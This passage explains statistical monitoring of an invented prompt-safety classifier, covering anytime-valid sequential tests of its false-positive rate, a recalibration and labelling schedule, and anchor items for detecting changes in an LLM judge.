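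An anytime-valid test lets the operator look as often as they like. It keeps a running product that measures the evidence for a higher rate. To test a limit of 1% against a possible rate of 2%, the product starts at 1, and each new harmless prompt multiplies it by

$$\frac{0.02}{0.01}=2\ \text{ if flagged},\qquad \frac{0.98}{0.99}\approx 0.99\ \text{ if not}$$

If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the product behaves like the money of a gambler who makes fair bets. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off when the true rate is 1%, however many times the operator checks.

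A week with 5 flags in 500 multiplies the product by 0.21, and a week with 10 multiplies it by 7.1. Starting from 1, the product passes 20 after two weeks at the higher level. After several months of good weeks, though, the product is tiny and would take much longer to reach 20. The operator can instead start a new product every week and raise an alarm when any of them reaches 20 × 52, or 1,040. This keeps the chance of a false alarm over the year within 5%.

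| Rule | Alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a year at a true rate of 1% | Average time to notice a rise to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weekly test | 10 flags in a week | 81% | 2 weeks |
| Alpha spending | 14 flags in a week | 3% | 7.5 weeks |
| Running products, restarted weekly | Any product reaches 1,040 | At most 5% | About 4 weeks |

The running products detect the rise sooner than alpha spending because they combine evidence from several weeks. Larger weekly samples would shorten the delay for either method.

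With 2% as the chosen rate, the product shrinks on average if the true rate is below about 1.4%, so a slow rise to 1.3% would probably go unnoticed. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) avoids picking one value by spreading the bet over many possible rates above the limit. It also proves that the prompts needn't be independent, as long as the chance that the next prompt raises a flag, given all the earlier results, stays within the limit. Several prompts from one user can break this condition, so the weekly sample, like the calibration set, should include only one per user.

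### Scheduling fresh labels and recalibration

A reasonable schedule for the invented classifier would be:

| When | What to do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update to the classifier, the main model or the prompt format | Score the stored harmless prompts again, reset the threshold if needed, then run in shadow | False-positive rate |
| Every week | Label a random sample of flagged prompts | False-positive rate and precision |
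| Every month | Label unflagged prompts, with extra labels near the threshold | Prevalence and misses |
| Every few months | Replace the oldest stored harmless prompts with recent ones | Keeps the stored set close to current traffic |
| When a new kind of attack appears | Build a separate test set for it | Detection rate on that attack |

The weekly check takes little work because nearly all traffic is harmless, so reviewers have to read only the flagged prompts. The monthly check takes far more work and remains imprecise when harm is rare, even with stratified sampling.

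Like the original calibration set, the stored set should include harmless prompts that the current classifier flags. The earlier formula for estimating a rare error rate gives the number of prompts needed. In Berlin's rounded version, estimating the rate to within a quarter of its target takes about 6,400 prompts for a 1% target and 64,000 for a 0.1% target.

If a model (the "judge") produces the weekly labels, an update to it can look like a change in the classifier. Li separates the two with anchors, a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. The judge rescores the anchors at regular intervals, and because the items and their human labels stay the same, any shift in the scores must come from the judge. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five new items, this method detected a real change of model version in all 60 streams on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With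 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset. Li's judges rated the quality of replies, so a safety judge might need a different number of anchors.

The response to an alarm depends on its cause. If harmless traffic has changed, the operator should collect recent harmless prompts, reset the threshold and restart the weekly test. If only prevalence has changed, a threshold based on a false-positive limit can stay, but one based on costs or review capacity must be recalculated. If detection has fallen because of a new attack, lowering the threshold recovers some of the loss but causes more false alarms. In the invented example, those extra false alarms would exceed the 1% limit, so the operator has to retrain the classifier or add another safeguard.
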